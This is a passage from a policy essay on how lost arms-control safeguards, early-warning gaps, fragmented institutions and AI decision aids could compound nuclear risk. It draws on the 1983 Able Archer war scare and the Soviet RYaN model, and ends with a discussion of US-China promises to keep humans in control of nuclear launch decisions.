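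The command system would have to make some decisions faster than people can. Guetlein said in September that it could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated. They also ask what the system would do with an object that could be a missile or debris, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the shift to automation. They warn that if one company built the whole decision system, it would become a single point of failure.

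Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior American military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command system. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests concentrated on that system and its software. The programme's deputy director said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but few details are public.

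Firing an interceptor by mistake could do harm, though it is much less serious than firing a nuclear missile. Horowitz cites the operators of American Patriot missile defences who, in 2003, relied too heavily on the system to tell friends from enemies and fired on friendly forces. In a crisis, an automated interceptor might destroy a Russian space rocket mistaken for a missile. If the program that made this mistake also supplied the president's warning display, the president might see what looked like a missile attack, with the defences apparently already fighting it.

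Supporters can reply that the shield would also protect American nuclear forces, which is another aim of Trump's order. A president who expected more missiles to survive in their silos would have less need to launch on warning. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* says it is hard to imagine that China or Russia would launch a massive first strike because the United States had decided to build Golden Dome. They are more likely to develop weapons to get past it, which would still damage arms-race stability.

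Guetlein warned in August that Golden Dome was at risk if Congress could not agree on how to fund it. Even if the United States never completes the programme, Russia and China may have to start developing their responses before they find out.

### Objections to the argument

Secure submarines are a strong reason to doubt that these losses make nuclear war more likely. If each side has missiles at sea that the other cannot find, a disarming strike is irrational, no matter how many warheads are on land or how many satellites have stopped working. This is largely right for an attack on the United States. American submarines also let a president wait after an alarm, and a president determined to wait would not need any of the three checks to work. But the checks still matter because the United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning. China and Russia also depend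 more on land-based missiles. Horowitz notes that Chinese missile submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, though he doubts that sensors could reliably track them there. In a crisis, China's decisions would depend less on whether the crews are safe than on whether leaders in Beijing believe the submarines will survive.

A second sensor or a spare satellite can compensate for a loss if it does not share the fault that caused it. Russia had no working early-warning satellites for part of 2015, and no disaster followed. But that year American and Russian inspectors still visited each other's bases, the ban on interfering with satellites was in force, and notifications arrived as usual. Because relations were already poor after Russia seized Crimea, the case shows that a state can manage without one of these safeguards in a tense period, but it is weaker evidence that a state could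 manage without several at once.

Horowitz and Wan disagree about whether danger makes governments careful. Horowitz expects military leaders to avoid unreliable systems. Wan finds that governments know how a conflict could escalate but are not doing enough to prevent escalation, because they believe their advanced weapons will let them control it. Russia's restraint after the attacks on its radars and bombers supports Horowitz. But leaders who are careful during a crisis can still neglect the arrangements that would make the next one safer, and the failure of Washington and Moscow to replace New START supports Wan's view.

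Critics can also call the multiplication circular, because the 250-fold increase assumes that three independent checks stand between a false alarm and a launch, and that the losses have weakened all three. Nobody has measured how often a call to Moscow would have exposed a false alarm in 2019, or how often it would now. The calculation shows only that if a launch requires several checks to fail, and several have become weaker, adding the separate increases will underestimate the danger.

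Common-cause failure makes this criticism stronger. Suppose that 1 false alarm in 1,000 has a cause that defeats all three checks at once. With the supports intact, the chance of total failure is about 11 in 10,000 instead of 1. After the losses it is about 260 in 10,000. That is slightly higher than in the original calculation, but the increase is only about 24-fold because the risk before the losses was also much higher than in that calculation. The more hidden weaknesses the safeguards already shared before New START lapsed, the smaller the proportional increase that later losses could cause.

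## 1983 as a test of the argument

The closest precedent for the losses of 2026 is 1983, though it is not an exact one. American and Soviet negotiators were deadlocked, the Soviet warning satellites were new and unreliable, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was dying. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was searching the West for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Historians still disagree about how close the two countries came to war.

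### From deadlock to Able Archer

US-Soviet relations had been getting worse since the late 1970s. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty to limit long-range nuclear forces. By 1983 the main dispute was over NATO's plan to base new American missiles in Western Europe, including the Pershing II ballistic missile. Talks in Geneva had failed to settle it, and the first missiles were due at the end of the year.

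The most detailed American account of how this looked from Moscow is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The board estimated that older Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles, and that new radars and satellites had raised this to about 30 minutes by 1983. Even so, it thought Soviet leaders would usually have at most ten minutes to decide on a response after confirming an attack. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II would cut the total warning time for a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes.

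The eight-minute figure was based on a mistaken estimate of the Pershing II's range. Sources in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, put it at 2,500 kilometres, but it was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany. On paper, this error wiped out the gain from years of work on early warning and left the command system even less time to act, which is a real example of one weak support making others less useful.

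On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul with 269 people on board. Soviet officers had taken it for a spy plane. According to *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, privately told an East German colleague that the Soviets would not have fired had they known it was a passenger plane. Both governments hardened their public positions. Soviet officials reportedly concluded that Washington had engineered the incident to make sure the deployment of its new missiles went ahead. Late that month Andropov wrote that recent events had dispelled any illusion that American policy might improve.

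On 26 September the new Soviet satellites reported missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false, though he was never certain. In interviews years later he explained that the system had shown only five missiles, when he expected a first strike to involve hundreds, and that he did not trust such new equipment.

According to a popular account in The Conversation, Petrov broke protocol by not informing his superiors. But Miles writes that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's conclusion straight away. Miles's version has better evidence, including an interview with Petrov and a memoir by the general who commanded Soviet missile defences.

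Like the officers in the earlier table of three checks, Petrov checked his sensor readings against what he knew of the other side. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. That argument would have been less convincing a few months later, when Soviet planners feared that a handful of Pershing IIs could destroy their command posts.

NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons, from 7 to 11 November. The 1983 exercise tested new procedures for sending the orders. It also simulated the full transition from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier exercises had begun at general alert. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board counted more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights and found that Soviet units had moved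 nuclear weapons from storage by helicopter. The Soviet air force units involved suspended all other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw evidence of the alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The board thought this was correct but said the officers involved had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

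The arms talks broke down only after the exercise. When the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany, Andropov reportedly ordered his negotiators to leave Geneva and stay away until the Americans removed the missiles. The breakdown therefore cannot have caused the alert in early November, though the earlier deadlock may have contributed. The talks resumed in 1985.

### Operation RYaN and its computer model

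RYaN is a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents use VRYAN, which adds the word "surprise". The name referred to both a computer model and a worldwide effort to collect signs of war preparations. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated documents introduced by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, traces the KGB's work on RYaN with the Stasi, East Germany's security service, from 1981 to 1989.

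According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB developed the model in the 1970s to measure what Soviet officials called the "correlation of forces", the balance of power between the two sides. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board as saying the model had "over 40,000 weighted elements". These were reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. The state planning committee supplied secret data on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves, and about 200 KGB employees kept the database up to date.

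The model scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at a score of 60, but preferred 70. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage of the board's report, a Soviet pre-emptive attack would follow within weeks. But the board found no evidence that the model was part of any war plan, or that the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, had made contingency plans based on the scores.

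The model measured power, but KGB analysts used it to infer intentions, assuming that the United States might attack if its lead grew large enough. In Schelling's terms, they treated an estimate of what the United States could gain by striking first as evidence of P, the probability that it would. A fall in Soviet currency reserves could therefore make an American attack look more likely even though nothing had changed in Washington. The board suspected that top Soviet leaders found the numbers persuasive because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

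The other part of RYaN relied on people. In February 1983 the KGB instructed its London station, among others, to report every two weeks on preparations for an attack, even if there was nothing new. A KGB catalogue of indicators from November 1984, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, shows how wide the search became. Miles's summary of the indicators includes full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, the evacuation of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock.

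The London officers did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent what Moscow asked for. In March 1984 they forwarded a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable. They also reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which increased their worry.

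Suppose headquarters puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000 and treats each alarming report as twice as likely to arrive if an attack is coming. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 1 in 100. But if the stations would have sent the same ten reports anyway because Moscow had demanded them, the reports contain no information and the chance is still 1 in 100,000. Headquarters would therefore be wrong to count them as independent evidence. This kind of common-cause failure can happen even when the computers work correctly.

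Miles doubts that RYaN had much influence in 1983. A month before Able Archer, Kryuchkov told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The KGB did not settle its list of 292 indicators until 1986, and many officials distrusted the idea of using computers for this work. The Stasi's head of foreign intelligence, Markus Wolf, later called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

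The two accounts may partly describe different things. The model of the balance of power could have been running for years while the indicator-based warning system was still under development. A note by the Stasi (1984) on its talks with KGB experts in August 1984 describes such a system as new. Unredacted (2014), a National Security Archive blog, reports that other East German documents mention 300 new KGB posts for RYaN and hint at worries about a lack of "clear-headedness".

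The dates support Miles's argument because the score of 45 and the best examples of the reporting cycle come from 1984, too late to explain what Soviet forces did in November 1983.

### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that key Soviet leaders genuinely believed the United States was seeking a superiority that might lead it to strike first. A 1997 CIA historical study also found that Soviet fears were probably real and not just propaganda. The National Security Archive, a research group that campaigned to make the board's report public, describes the danger more starkly, saying that fear pushed Moscow to consider striking at the first sign of American preparations.

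The board was more careful about Able Archer itself. It thought Soviet commanders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack, but found the depth of that concern hard to judge. American intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation. The board suggested that the Soviet Union might have kept its preparations small and secret to avoid provoking the attack it feared. This is possible but hard to test, because a lack of visible preparations then counts as evidence of fear.

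Much of the public story of a near-war comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Miles notes that he and others have found no copy in the archives they have searched. He relies instead on East German and Czechoslovak reports, Soviet records and interviews with former officials. An East German report written before the exercise described its scenario accurately and explained that the nuclear strikes in it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers were also listening to the circuits NATO would use to order the release of nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order.

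The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, a member at the time, later said that the exercise had never come up. On 24 November the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into their airspace.

An important point of dispute is when the alert ended. Miles dates its end to 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear use. A government that feared a real attack under cover of the exercise would have been very unlikely to relax that day. The board wrote only that the alert had evidently ended by 11 November, which is compatible with Miles's date, but it also found that flights were suspended until the 10th.

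Miles makes the stronger case in arguing that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that week. His evidence has gaps, since the KGB's archives remain closed and former officials had reasons to play down their alarm. Calm in East Berlin also does not prove that the bedridden Andropov was calm. But several independent kinds of evidence support Miles's conclusion.

The board is more convincing about the longer period. Before 1980, Soviet missile submarines on duty had to be ready to fire within four hours of an order. By the mid-1980s they could fire within 20 minutes. Such a change is dangerous even if nobody expects war in a particular week, because faster procedures leave less time to discover a mistake. Miles himself quotes Andropov telling the Stasi's chief in 1981 that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war".

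### The supports then and now

| Support | 1983 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on long-range forces | SALT II unratified, though both sides broadly observed it | None in force; Russia promises to respect the New START limits as long as the United States does |
| On-site inspections | None | None since 2020 |
| Protection of monitoring satellites | The ABM Treaty banned interference | No specific treaty ban |
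| Early warning | Soviet satellites new and prone to false alarms | Russian satellites few and their condition disputed; American replacements late |
| Nuclear command | Soviet leader gravely ill; probably no more than three people able to authorise a launch | AI entering intelligence and planning; its role in judging attacks unknown |
| Contact between governments | Hotline; arms talks until late in the year | Hotline and launch notifications; no US–Russian arms talks |
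| China | Small nuclear force | Fast-growing force, moving towards launch on warning |

In 1983 neither side had ever had inspections, so neither had built its estimates around them. Both relied on satellites, which a treaty protected. In 2026, by contrast, the two countries have lost inspections they had used for years, as well as the legal protection for satellites, their main remaining source of information.

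Other comparisons favour the present. Neither the agreement to notify missile launches nor the centres that carry the notices existed in 1983. The forces are also much smaller. The Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic weapons in the late 1970s, about four times as many as Russia deploys now.

### What the two readings imply

If Able Archer nearly led to war, the case supports the argument's second premise, that each loss makes the others matter more. A routine exercise would have become dangerous because the Soviet government had little warning time, a sick leader and an intelligence service that rewarded alarm, and none of these problems alone would explain the danger.

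If Miles is right, several supports were weak and the leaders still did not panic, which counts against any claim that such losses must produce a crisis. But the Warsaw Pact had other ways to check what NATO was doing, including a spy, access to NATO's signals and experience of earlier exercises. In the previous example, three weakened checks all failed together in one of every 40 false alarms. Adding a fourth independent check that fails once in 100 times would reduce that rate to one in 4,000. Because one good source can make up for several poor ones, the calm of November 1983 is consistent with the idea that risks multiply.

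Rupp's reporting was also outside any treaty, and NATO did not know how much it was benefiting from it. Schelling advised that a state may gain from improving its rival's warning system, and Rupp's reports to the other side probably made NATO safer in this way, although NATO never intended it. Nobody outside government knows whether Russia, China or the United States has anyone as well placed today.

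As with the longer record of false alarms, the absence of war is weak evidence about which reading is right. Peace was likely whether the chance of war that autumn was 1 per cent or 10 per cent, and only 1.1 times as likely in the first case as in the second.

One case is also not enough to separate the effect of the combination from the effects of its parts. That would require comparison with similar periods in which only the arms talks had stalled or only the satellites were unreliable, and no such periods exist. The events of 1983 did not fully coincide either. Petrov's alarm came about six weeks before Able Archer, when no large nuclear exercise was under way and Soviet aircraft were not on special alert. If the satellites had made the same error on 8 November, during the exercise, he would have had more reason to believe the warning of five missiles.

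## Who monitors each system, and what each cannot see

In 1984 the American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disputed this only in 1990, after reviewing evidence that several agencies had held for years. The argument's fourth premise is that no institution today puts together the evidence on treaties, satellites, warning and AI. If that is true, governments could again learn how dangerous a period was long after it had ended.

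### The bodies and their tasks

| Body | Main task | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation | Judges whether other states keep their agreements, and prepares talks | Threats in space and hostile uses of AI, which another bureau handles |
| State Department's risk reduction centre | Exchanges missile-launch notices with Russia | Judging what a launch means |
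| US intelligence agencies | Estimate foreign forces and intentions | American forces and plans |
| US Strategic Command | Runs nuclear forces and oversees the nuclear command system | Negotiating limits and building satellites |
| US Space Force | Builds and operates warning satellites | Estimating other states' warheads |
| Pentagon's AI office | Helps the armed forces adopt AI | Running the nuclear command system |
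| Bilateral Consultative Commission | Dealt with New START disputes; lapsed with the treaty | China, early warning and AI |
| Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Review, usually every five years, how states carry out the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined |
| Conference on Disarmament, Geneva | Negotiates disarmament treaties, but has long been deadlocked | Treating nuclear and space risks as one subject |
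| UN talks on space security | Discuss weapons and behaviour in space | Decisions to launch nuclear weapons |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Discuss weapons that select and attack targets without a person | Nuclear weapons and decision support |
| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | Draft voluntary principles | Checking whether states follow them |

The State Department used to have one bureau for arms control, which included an office for space security, and another for nonproliferation. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told the Senate that the two were "often at odds". In July 2025 the department merged them and gave space, cyberspace and malicious AI to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. A diplomat preparing for talks on Russian warheads now works in a different bureau from one who follows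 Russian satellites. Both bureaus report to DiNanno, who also oversees counterterrorism, drug enforcement and arms sales.

Strategic Command has the widest view of any American body in the table. It commands the nuclear forces, depends on early warning and has been responsible for the whole nuclear command system since 2018. But the Space Force builds the warning satellites, and US Space Command defends them. Writing in Defense News in 2021, Rebecca Hersman and Maxwell Simon of CSIS pointed out that Strategic Command, Space Command and Cyber Command must work together to protect nuclear command, and asked whether their partial independence was hindering this. The division of work within space is also unclear. Mesch (2025), in *Mitchell Institute*, reports that an American air-power think tank wants the Pentagon to clarify which space roles belong to the armed services and which to the intelligence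 agencies.

Specialists call such divisions "stovepipes" because information rises inside each organisation without crossing to the next. Dwyer (2020), in *Cross-domain Competition*, a CSIS study of the American military, accepts that some division is unavoidable. Boundaries let people build specialist knowledge and break a large problem into manageable parts. They become a risk when separate organisations share a mission, especially when those organisations have to develop technology that works together.

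Less is public about Russia. Its Aerospace Forces run the warning satellites and radars, its Strategic Rocket Forces command the land-based missiles, and its Foreign Ministry handles arms control. The General Staff and the president's Security Council could combine what they know, but neither explains how. Russian diplomats insist on linking arms control to other disputes, and the Federation of American Scientists quotes Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, rejecting American attempts to separate them. This bargaining position does not show that Russian warning officers know what the diplomats know. In 1995 Norway notified the Russian government of a rocket launch, but the notice did not reach the radar crew.

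In April 2024, China split its Strategic Support Force into separate arms for aerospace, cyberspace and information support, according to *Why the US cyber force debate reveals deeper problems*, an article on the careers website Security Careers Help. The Rocket Force runs the land-based missiles. All of them answer to the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, which is the obvious place to combine their reports. But by early 2026 the commission had lost most of its members to investigations, and outsiders cannot tell who now does that work.

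### Narrow mandates

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Such a weapon is both a nuclear problem and a space problem, and in an essay for SIPRI later that year, Nivedita Raju and Sarah Erickson found that no UN body had yet addressed the overlap. The UN committee on outer space deals with peaceful uses and has no explicit security items on its agenda. The Conference on Disarmament lists nuclear war and an arms race in space as separate items. In the General Assembly's First Committee, which debates disarmament, national statements and resolutions take up most of the time. NPT meetings concentrate on carrying out the treaty.

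The Security Council has the authority to discuss the whole problem, but its members disagreed about what the problem was when they debated weapons in space in 2024. Before Russia vetoed a resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit that April, China and Russia tried to widen it to cover all weapons in space. Their amendment failed, and so did a resolution of their own in May.

Some of these limits come more from habit than from rules. Raju and Erickson note that a state can raise a security concern even if a forum's mandate does not mention it. The General Assembly has since merged two planned groups on space security into one, where any member could bring up nuclear warning satellites. At an NPT meeting in 2024, some states supported work on how AI and cyber operations could multiply nuclear risks.

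The UN talks on autonomous weapons do not cover military AI that only advises a commander, because they take place under a convention on conventional weapons and advisory software is not a weapon. The text of the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul called for human control over actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out, which could cover an AI summary in a briefing. China did not endorse it, and nobody verifies whether the countries that did are complying. Wilfred Wan writes in an essay for the Global Challenges Foundation that international work on AI and nuclear weapons has focused mainly on the nuclear command system. He is more worried about the mixing of conventional and nuclear missions.

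A wider mandate can also make agreement harder. The 2026 NPT review conference covered disarmament, the spread of weapons and civilian nuclear energy, and the treaty's members had to agree on the whole text. The conference ended without agreement on 22 May after four weeks. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran and argues that review conferences should not focus on regional issues. The draft had already lost its call for Washington and Moscow to start negotiating a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty remains in force, but its members have failed to agree at three review conferences in a row. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions in all three areas.

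### Secrecy

Officials need separate permission to see different kinds of secrets. An engineer who knows how a warning satellite could fail and a war planner who knows which launch options depend on it may each lack the other's information. Both could report accurately without either learning that the fault has removed the president's last independent check.

The Pentagon has acknowledged this problem in its space programmes. At the end of 2023 it replaced a roughly twenty-year-old policy that had kept many of them in small, highly restricted compartments. Officials said the old rules had made it hard to share information with allies and even within the department. The change shows that secrecy rules can remain in force after the reasons for them have gone. The new policy is itself secret, so outsiders cannot tell from the change how much nuclear planners can now see.

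Some secrecy is justified, as it was for the unlisted verification satellites. An attacker could use a public list of which warning displays run the same program to find where one fault could do the most damage. But this secrecy also keeps outside researchers from finding the weakness before an attacker does.

### Different measures of success

DiNanno told the Senate what the merged bureau had achieved in just over six months. It had brought one civil nuclear agreement into force and finished negotiating five more. Visa denials to protect sensitive technology had more than doubled in 2025, and the bureau had made over 100 diplomatic requests to stop shipments that could help in building missiles. These results are useful and countable. DiNanno also claimed significant progress in talks with other nuclear powers, but gave no figures. The misunderstandings that such talks prevent are hard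 to count, so the bureau can do less of this work without making its annual report look worse.

Even with good measures, offices that each monitor only one check can miss a large rise in the combined risk. Suppose three offices each monitor one of the checks in the earlier example, where separate losses made a false alarm 250 times as likely to get past all three. Each office must alert the White House only if its check becomes more than three times as likely to fail. The second sensor's failure rate then rises from 1 to 3 per cent, and the failure rates of the officers' comparison and the call to the other government each rise from 10 to 30 per cent. No office has crossed its threshold, so none reports a problem, yet the chance that all three checks fail has risen 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3). Stricter thresholds would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. With a threshold of two, the combined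 risk could still rise eightfold without any office reporting it.

### Different vocabularies

Officers who watch infrared data use "warning" to mean a few minutes' notice, while intelligence analysts use it to mean signs that build up over months. If both groups tell a leader that "warning is good", they may be describing different systems, one of which may have just failed.

Governments have the same difficulty. In 2021 the United States and Russia opened a "strategic stability dialogue". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* describes how Washington wanted a future agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, while Moscow also wanted to discuss non-nuclear weapons, missile defence and space. The two sides met three times before the United States broke off the talks over the invasion of Ukraine. They disagreed mainly about interests, which shared definitions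 would not have resolved, but the title of the talks let each side arrive with a different agenda. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT had already published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, after years of work led by China.

Experts outside government also tend to work in separate fields. In January 2026 the Secure World Foundation and the Carnegie Endowment held a private meeting of specialists in nuclear policy, space security and commercial space. Brett and Samson (2026), in *From Silos to Strategy*, say it was the first to bring the three groups together. That is probably true only of all three at once, since Project Ploughshares' *From Stockholm to Islamabad* describes a SIPRI workshop on nuclear weapons and space the previous spring. Including companies was still useful because private satellites now do military work and their operators may be the first to notice interference.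 Participants found the channels between governments and operators very underdeveloped, and suggested common terminology as one of the easier improvements. They also discussed whether US confidence in its technological lead could create blind spots in a crisis.

### Staff cuts

The State Department laid off roughly 1,350 people in July 2025. Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025) reports that the cuts eliminated the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team. The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025), an opinion post, objects that nobody with the necessary experience remains to guide American participation in the UN's disarmament bodies, which continue to meet. The department's intelligence bureau also lost several senior analysts working on Russia and Ukraine in the layoffs, according to Kyiv Independent's *US State Department fires Russia and Ukraine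 analysts in recent layoffs*.

In September 2025 a group of Democratic members of Congress wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that experts on verification and nuclear testing had gone. In the letter, published by the Office of Representative John Garamendi, they complained of "a lack of clarity" about who was now responsible for several subjects, and asked who would represent the United States at the Conference on Disarmament, in the five-power talks and at the NPT review.

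The number of senior foreign service officers has continued to fall, reaching 725 in October 2026, down about 40 per cent from January 2025, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*. A cut of that size can remove a larger share of informal contacts than of people. Ten experts who all know one another form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2). If four leave, the remaining six form only 15, so a 40 per cent cut in people removes two-thirds of the connections. Real offices are less fully connected, but an experienced official who has worked in several of them is often the person who notices that two reports describe the same problem.

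The cuts extend beyond the State Department. The Federation of American Scientists lists reduced funding at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and at the nonproliferation office of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) cites a GAO finding that the NNSA has lost more staff than it had recently gained. *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a feature in Arms Control Today, argues that the government is losing the capacity to prepare for negotiations.

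The State Department denies that any of this has done harm. Its spokesman, Tommy Pigott, told CNN that the reorganisation had removed redundant positions and made the department faster (Hansler 2026, *As global crises multiply*). Outside government, the Carnegie Endowment called the merger an opportunity to strengthen arms control work, though it asked how the department would staff and fund the new structure. Kimball (2025) notes in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* that governments of both parties had reshuffled these offices four times since the late 1990s.

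Departures alone do not prove that a government has lost a capability, and most of the people who left did not work on nuclear weapons. The elimination of a whole team is stronger evidence. The NPT conferences of 2015 and 2022 failed with those experts still in place, so it would be wrong to blame the cuts for the failure of the latest conference.

### The bodies meant to join the pieces

The strongest objection to the fourth premise is that governments already have institutions for combining specialist advice. In the United States the National Security Council does this for the president. Its staff can call in diplomats, intelligence officers and commanders, and can see material that each of them cannot. But President Trump has reduced the council. According to *Hollowed-out US State Dept strains diplomacy, struggles to manage Iran war*, an Associated Press report in Business Standard, a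 small group around the president now makes decisions without the planning and expert analysis the council would usually have provided. The State Department disputed the report's account of the department's performance. Marco Rubio is both secretary of state and national security adviser, which could bring diplomacy and White House planning closer together but also leaves him with two demanding jobs.

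The Joint Staff brings the armed services together for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Strategic Command's exercises involve other commands, so officers may well have practised losing a satellite during a nuclear crisis. The public cannot know whether those exercises also used a wider range for the number of Russian warheads or included a faulty AI summary in the briefing. The Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon unit that compared long-term military trends, used to handle questions that crossed organisational boundaries. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to close and asked for a plan to rebuild it in another form.

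The "failsafe" review came closest to examining warning and command together. Congress ordered this independent study in December 2021 to cover the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, the nuclear command system and the systems that detect and assess an attack. Its reviewers, unlike most of the bodies in the table, could follow an error from a sensor to a launch order. The government has published no detailed findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers considered AI tools that reach nuclear commanders from conventional networks. Congress also set the review's terms more than four years before New START expired. A review of American systems would not have covered what Russian officers think when inspections stop, or how they would interpret an American precaution.

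The governments of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can discuss such questions in the five-power process. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that American proposals there for working groups, launch notices and crisis communication had not gained consensus by May. On 6 July China tested a submarine-launched missile, reportedly with little advance notice to the United States. In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found that their statement set out no steps.

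The Senate Armed Services Committee wants Pentagon officials to brief the defence committees on nuclear and space risk reduction together. The committee did not include AI or the reliability of early warning in its request.

The public evidence therefore does not establish that no institution sees the whole. The National Security Council, the Joint Staff and the failsafe reviewers all had access to much more information than any outside critic, and one of them may have produced a secret assessment of the combined risk. The public record shows only that no government has published such an assessment or named an office responsible for keeping one up to date, and that no international body has the mandate, members and information to produce one. Russia and China are too secretive to support even a tentative conclusion about whether any of their institutions sees the whole.

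### What an integrated assessment would have to track

An American assessment would need at least six kinds of evidence, most of which different organisations hold.

| What to track | Why it affects the other supports | Who probably holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The range, as well as the midpoint, of each estimate of foreign warheads | A wide range makes a report of a large attack harder to dismiss | Intelligence agencies |
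| Each unexplained satellite outage, and the time needed to find its cause | Until officers know the cause, they depend more on radar and on the other government's word | Space Force and intelligence agencies |
| Which warning displays share data or software | Two alarms with one cause count as one | Strategic Command and contractors |
| Every point at which AI output enters a nuclear briefing | A leader may mistake a program's guess for an observation | Scattered, and perhaps incomplete |
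| Minutes left for the president after each step | Less time means that officers can use fewer of the other checks | Strategic Command and the White House |
| How quickly Moscow and Beijing answer a question, and whether the answer can be checked | A slow or unverifiable answer cannot correct a faulty sensor | State Department and Pentagon |

As well as assessing each of the six items separately, the assessors would have to check all 15 pairs to see whether a decline in one item makes the other less useful. They would also need a rule for raising the alarm when several items worsen slightly at once, even if none crosses its own threshold. Exercises could supply some evidence by presenting officers with the same silent satellite twice, first with a narrow range for the estimated number of warheads and then with a wide one, to see whether they ask for different things.

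Russia's view would be the hardest part to assess. American agencies can count Russian satellites, but they can only infer how many of them Russian officers trust. An assessment that covered only American systems could recommend dispersing bombers earlier without noting that this would look to Russia like preparation for an attack.

The Soviet RYaN programme shows how badly integration can go. Its single score hid how weak much of the evidence was, and its reporting rules rewarded alarming reports. An integrated assessment would therefore have to keep each source visible, record which reports share an origin, and let an office report no change without seeming negligent.

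## Which measures would separate the risks

Governments would have to act to stop the loss of one safeguard from weakening another, since even a complete assessment would only describe the problem. They could, for instance, restore a check on warhead numbers so that estimates no longer rest on satellites and software alone. The value of such a measure depends on which of these effects it prevents, whether other governments can verify it, and whether the United States, Russia and China would accept it. Since 2024 the three have mostly made promises that are easy to accept but hard to verify.

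### Promises before Shenzhen

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month Congress made it US policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the need for people to act before a president's decision takes effect. This is slightly broader than the Lima statement because it covers communications as well as the decision. But it binds only the United States, and it does not cover the intelligence reports and warning assessments that a president receives before deciding.

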